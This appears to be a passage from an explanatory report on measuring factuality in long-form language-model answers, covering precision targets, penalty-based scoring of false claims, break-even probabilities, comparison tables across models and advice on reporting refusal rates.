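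To make training examples, they had Mistral-7B write biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split each biography into claims, and Mistral-7B estimated the probability that each was true. A program then deleted the least certain claims one at a time until the biography's factual precision reached a target, and GPT-4 rewrote what was left. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples, plus some for validation. The test used biographies of another 183 people.

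| Share of answers that met the target | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original model, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained model, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Putting a target in the prompt did not help the original model. Training helped, but at every level more than three-quarters of the answers still missed the target. The gain at 80% is about five biographies out of 183, which could be chance, but the gain at 100% is much too large to be chance.

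The trained model also met the 100% precision target more often than any easier target. Any answer with 100% precision also meets an 80% target, so a user who wanted 80% would have been more likely to get it by requesting 100%. This is probably because answers to the 100% request were short. If errors are independent, about 24% of answers would be flawless whether they had five claims that were each 75% likely to be true or two claims that were each 49% likely. We therefore can't infer much about accuracy from this result without knowing the number of claims.

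Gong and colleagues plot precision against informativeness and conclude that training shifts the frontier outward, although they describe the gap as small. There is some doubt about this conclusion because the paper defines informativeness in two ways. The plot should use the definition in the metrics section, which counts all claims, true or false. Counting false claims does not matter when two models have the same precision, because the one with more claims also has more supported claims. The other definition divides by length, which could change the result, since a longer answer can have more supported claims but fewer per word.

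### Putting a price on each error

An evaluator can state the balance openly by choosing a cost *c* for each false claim, measured in supported claims:

score = supported claims − *c* × false claims.

A further claim with probability *p* of being true changes the expected score by *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), so it is worth adding when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*).

This break-even probability does not depend on the rest of the answer, unlike the one under F1@K. The table applies the score to the three answers about the Panama Canal. The last column uses a perfect relevance filter, which leaves C with ten claims, all true.

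| *c* | Break-even probability | A | B | C | C, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 34 | 57 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 28 | 54 | 10 |
| 4 | 80% | 5 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 5 | −20 | 30 | 10 |

B beats A until *c* passes about 4.8, because B has 29 more supported claims and six more false ones (29 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.8). Without the filter, C beats both at every value of *c* in the table, so this score needs a relevance check as much as the others do.

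The same division works for any two models if one makes more supported claims and more false claims than the other. The table uses the per-answer averages from earlier sections. Some of the false-claim figures are estimates, and the figures for QwQ-32B and Qwen 2.5 are for unsupported claims.

| More detailed model | Less detailed model | Extra supported claims | Extra false claims | More detailed model wins if *c* is below |
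|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 5.4 | 23 | 0.2 |
| o3 | gpt-5-thinking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B before all-or-nothing training (LongFact) | The same model after it | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

If a false claim does as much harm as a supported one does good, gpt-5-thinking is better than o3, but GPT-4o is slightly better than gpt-5-main despite its higher hallucination rate. The all-or-nothing training is worthwhile only for a user who would give up more than three correct claims to avoid one false one.

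Scores like this are common for short questions. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggested giving one point for a correct answer, none for declining and −*p* for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted answers right, which none of their eight models did. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) starts from the threshold τ and gives 1 − τ for a correct answer and −τ for a wrong one, which is the same rule on a different scale.

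OpenAI researchers recommend stating the confidence threshold in the question. For a threshold *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), or 3 points at 75% and 9 at 90%. (Their paper prints 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake.) They argue that if the threshold is not stated, no imperfect model can be best in general, because a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a less cautious one under others. If the question states the threshold, one model could adjust to it and score best under every penalty.

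### What should a comparison report?

The best way to compare two models is to test both at several answer lengths. An evaluator can request answers of 100, 300 and 500 words, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and then compare the models' hallucination rates where their answers contain similar numbers of supported claims. The figures below are invented.

| Requested length | Model X: supported claims | Model X: hallucination rate | Model Y: supported claims | Model Y: hallucination rate |
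|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 9 | 2% | 14 | 3% |
| 300 words | 25 | 6% | 36 | 6% |
| 500 words | 38 | 11% | 55 | 9% |

At 100 words, X seems more accurate, but Y gives more information, and X's rate would probably be about 3% if it gave 14 supported claims. For detailed answers, Y is clearly better, giving 36 supported claims at a rate of 6%, while X gives 38 at 11%. Comparing answers of the same length would have hidden this, because Y fits more claims into the same number of words.

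If the evaluator can test only one length, the most useful figures to publish are the average numbers of supported and false claims per answer. Readers can use them to calculate the hallucination rate, F1@K, or the penalty for a false claim at which the two models tie.

A fair comparison also requires the same prompts, claim extractor and evidence for both models. When Amatya and colleagues tested five methods for improving factuality on one base model, almost none of the published gains remained. Only two long-answer results were significantly better than the untrained model's, and one of those came from FAITH's one-sentence answers. The researchers used shorter training runs than the original papers, so this does not prove that the methods fail. They also found that scores changed more when they switched the evidence source than when they switched the method.

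Evaluators should report refusal rates separately. In the same study, a model trained with FLAME got 21.5% of its attempted SimpleQA answers right, compared with 18.1% for the model without FLAME training. It did this by declining 85% of the questions instead of 81%, and it answered slightly fewer questions correctly overall. Evaluators should also state how they count answers that contain no claims. On general factual questions, the FAITH model's precision was 10% if such answers scored zero and 78% if they were left out.

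Finally, a comparison needs a measure of helpfulness, such as a win rate or a score on a question-specific checklist. Amatya and colleagues recommend at least a relevance check, along with claim counts and refusal rates.

### Why one cost does not fit every claim

A fixed *c* makes models simple to rank, but nobody can say which value is right. Wei and colleagues call the choice "somewhat arbitrary", and the OpenAI paper says that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users.

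Errors within a single answer also differ in how much harm they do. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, deducts 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for one that, for example, reverses the main conclusion. If several false claims come from the same mistake, it penalizes them only once. It penalizes only claims that the evidence contradicts, so an answer loses no points for an obscure true claim. This scoring reflects the harm from errors more closely, but someone has to judge how serious each error is.

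The harm of omitting a claim also varies. If a claim is worth *v* when true and does harm *c* when false, it is worth including when its probability of being true, *p*, is greater than *c* ÷ (*v* + *c*). A warning about a dangerous drug interaction might have a *v* of 10 and a *c* of 1, because a false alarm only leads the patient to ask a pharmacist, so it would be worth including at a probability of 10%. A specific dose with a *v* of 1 and a *c* of 20 would need a probability above 95%. Using one threshold for both could omit a warning worth including or include a dose that is too uncertain.

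Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt lets it vary between uses, but not between claims. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with a fixed penalty gives a model a single attitude to risk, and instead trains models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. In an earlier attempt at this, changing the target did not change the model's behaviour. The model must also estimate its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that a scoring rule gives the model an incentive to act on that estimate but does not make the estimate accurate.
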